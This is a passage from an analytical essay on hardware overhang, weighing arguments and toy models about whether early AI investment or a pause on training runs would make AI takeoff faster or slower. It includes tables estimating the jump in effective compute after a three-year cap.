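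This argument holds only if the supply of chips is largely independent of how fast companies develop AI. Evidence since then suggests that it isn't. Sales of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. If faster AI progress causes companies to build more chips, it doesn't simply use up a fixed surplus.

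A supporter could reply that people use these chips for AI every day, which gives society some time to adapt, whereas there would be no warning if the chips were idle. That time helps society adjust to the effects of weaker AI, but a company could still replace the old model on all of its chips as soon as it has trained a much better one.

The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar point in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* It calls racing ahead suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to make AI reliably care about what its developers want. It argues that if training AI is the computational bottleneck, finishing the training frees hardware to run many copies. If running AI is the bottleneck, the first system could still discover algorithms and chip designs that soon let a thousand better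 ones run. There is plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses only about as much as a large light bulb.

The copies calculation supports the first of these arguments at any date. The second depends on a single AI finding large improvements quickly, which is part of the disagreement over takeoff. The website also accuses Altman of using overhang as an excuse, because he went on to build far more hardware. That is a reason to doubt his motives, but the argument could still be right. The stronger objection is that his building increased the quantity he had argued for keeping small.

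Hadshar and Lintz's readers raised the more basic problem that no company can simply choose a slow takeoff. One reader compared two possible worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and accelerating AI lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the second, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and accelerating raises that chance from 5% to 50%. With those numbers, accelerating is better unless the first world is more than about 98% likely. But that result depends almost entirely on the jump from 5% to 50%, for which the reader gives no evidence.

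### A model in which early spending backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* tries to quantify the trade-off. Its author initially thought that early investment might soften takeoff, but built a model in which it did the opposite.

In the model, AI's capability is the sum of three logarithms, for money spent on training, computation per dollar, and capability per unit of computation. Takeoff begins when the total reaches a fixed threshold of 36, meaning the equivalent of 10³⁶ operations. Each of the three is a pool of possible progress, and the speed at the start of takeoff is

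speed = sum over the three pools of (size × share left × rate of use)

The threshold is fixed, so progress from one pool leaves more in the others. If companies reach takeoff mainly by spending money, more of the possible software progress is still left at that point. Software is the largest pool and the one AI can use up most quickly. More investment also buys a bigger cluster, which can run more AI researchers. In the model, the rate of software progress during takeoff is therefore proportional to the fourth root of investment, so 16 times as much money doubles the rate.

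The author then tripled the rate at which companies use up the investment pool before takeoff:

| Version | Normal investment | Faster investment |
|---|---|---|
| Without the effect of more copies | 25.5 | 28 |
| With the effect of more copies | 24 | 52 |

The numbers give the peak rate of progress in orders of magnitude per year. They shouldn't be read as predictions, and the author says only the relative changes matter. Most of the increase comes from running more copies, since the larger software pool alone adds only 10%.

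In the model, pausing software research has the same kind of effect as investing more, because more software progress then remains when takeoff starts. If timelines are long enough that companies will reach their spending limit anyway, early investment doesn't change the speed of takeoff.

Several parts of this are arbitrary. The author set the rates so that takeoff would begin around 2040 and made all progress 100 times faster once it began. The whole project took only 33 hours. The result also follows fairly directly from assuming that software is the pool AI can use fastest. If a shortage of experiments held software back, as it does when labour can't replace compute, adding copies would matter much less.

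One reader objected that the model holds the investment pool fixed. In reality the pool grows with the world's supply of AI chips, so spending early gives it less time to grow. This reader instead measures the share of the world's chips that the largest training run uses. The 10²⁷-operation run in the example would use about 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, so a company with all of them could train on a hundred times as many. Much of that pool remains, though the leading companies are absorbing it. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's AI computing power and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 80% within five years.

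### Would a pause store up a jump?

The same idea supports an argument against pausing AI development. If governments cap the size of training runs, chips and algorithms may keep improving, and companies may use all of the accumulated gains at once when the cap ends. AI Impacts points out that companies would both need the cap to end suddenly, or a way around it, and need to be able to catch up with where they would have been without it. If they only resume at the old rate, the pause delays progress without causing a jump.

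*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would slow every input to AI progress, because companies would have less reason to buy chips, fund research or hire people. In the comments, a reader defended the opposite view with numbers for a three-year pause. Three generations of Nvidia chips would each be four times better, so a dollar would buy 64 times as much computation. Algorithms would improve at least as much, which would bring the combined gain to at least 4,096 times. If companies also doubled their spending each year, the first training run after the pause would be effectively about 32,000 times larger.

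Those rates are too high. Epoch AI's figure of 1.3x a year for cost-effectiveness gives 2.2x over three years instead of 64x. The next table combines that figure with other assumptions about algorithms and spending. The last column converts each total into years of ordinary progress, using Crox's rate of 12-fold growth in effective compute a year.

| What happens during a three-year cap | Computation per dollar | Algorithms | Spending | Total | Ordinary progress stored up |
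|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's assumptions | 64x | 64x | 8x | 32,768x | 4.2 years |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year | 2.2x | 27x | 8x | About 470x | 2.5 years |
| Algorithms improve 1.5x a year | 2.2x | 3.4x | 8x | About 59x | 1.6 years |
| The same, with no growth in spending | 2.2x | 3.4x | 1x | About 7x | 10 months |

With the reader's numbers, a three-year pause would store up more than three years of progress, which can't be right unless the pause itself sped up progress. The other rows still show a sizeable jump when the pause ends. A cap on only the largest training runs would probably be closer to the second or third row than to the last, because research on smaller models and sales of existing AI would continue.

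The 1.5x rate for algorithms is the small-scale estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Companies under a cap could still train models as large as today's, so the true rate would probably be between 1.5x and 3x.

Chip production is harder to judge. The case against overhang risk rests partly on doubt that Nvidia would keep expanding if its largest customers stopped training bigger models. The reader replied that chips have many other uses, including running existing AI. Epoch AI's figures partly support both views. The five best-resourced AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the rest went to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements. But OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry. Prices for renting chips rose about 30% in 2026, and in a market this short of supply, other customers would probably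 take at least some of the chips that frontier companies no longer wanted.

Even a large fall in demand would not stop hardware from accumulating. Suppose chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, the total stock becomes about 16 times larger in three years. If half of the market stops growing, the stock becomes 9 times larger. If all sales stay flat, it still almost triples, because each year's chips add to those already installed. A pause would slow the accumulation a great deal, but only a restriction on chip production could prevent it.

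Companies would also need time to use the surplus, because they would have to gather chips from other uses, connect them and finish a training run lasting months. AI Impacts adds that a company does better at a run of 10²⁸ operations if it did one of 10²⁷ the year before, and a pause would take away that practice. A pause would also reduce the revenue and excitement that attract money and researchers. A government could spread out the remaining jump in training compute by raising the cap gradually instead of ending it on a fixed date.

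Whether a pause helps then depends on whether the time gained is worth more than the time lost. Suppose that without a pause, researchers would have 24 months to work with AI advanced enough to teach them about dangerous systems, and that a three-year pause followed by rapid catch-up would cut this to 12. They would gain 36 months with weaker systems and lose 12 with stronger ones, so the pause would be worthwhile unless a month with the stronger systems was worth more than three with the weaker. One of Hadshar and Lintz's readers thought a month with the stronger systems was worth ten with the weaker. In that case, the same pause would do harm if the catch-up shortened researchers' time with the stronger systems by more than about three and a half months.
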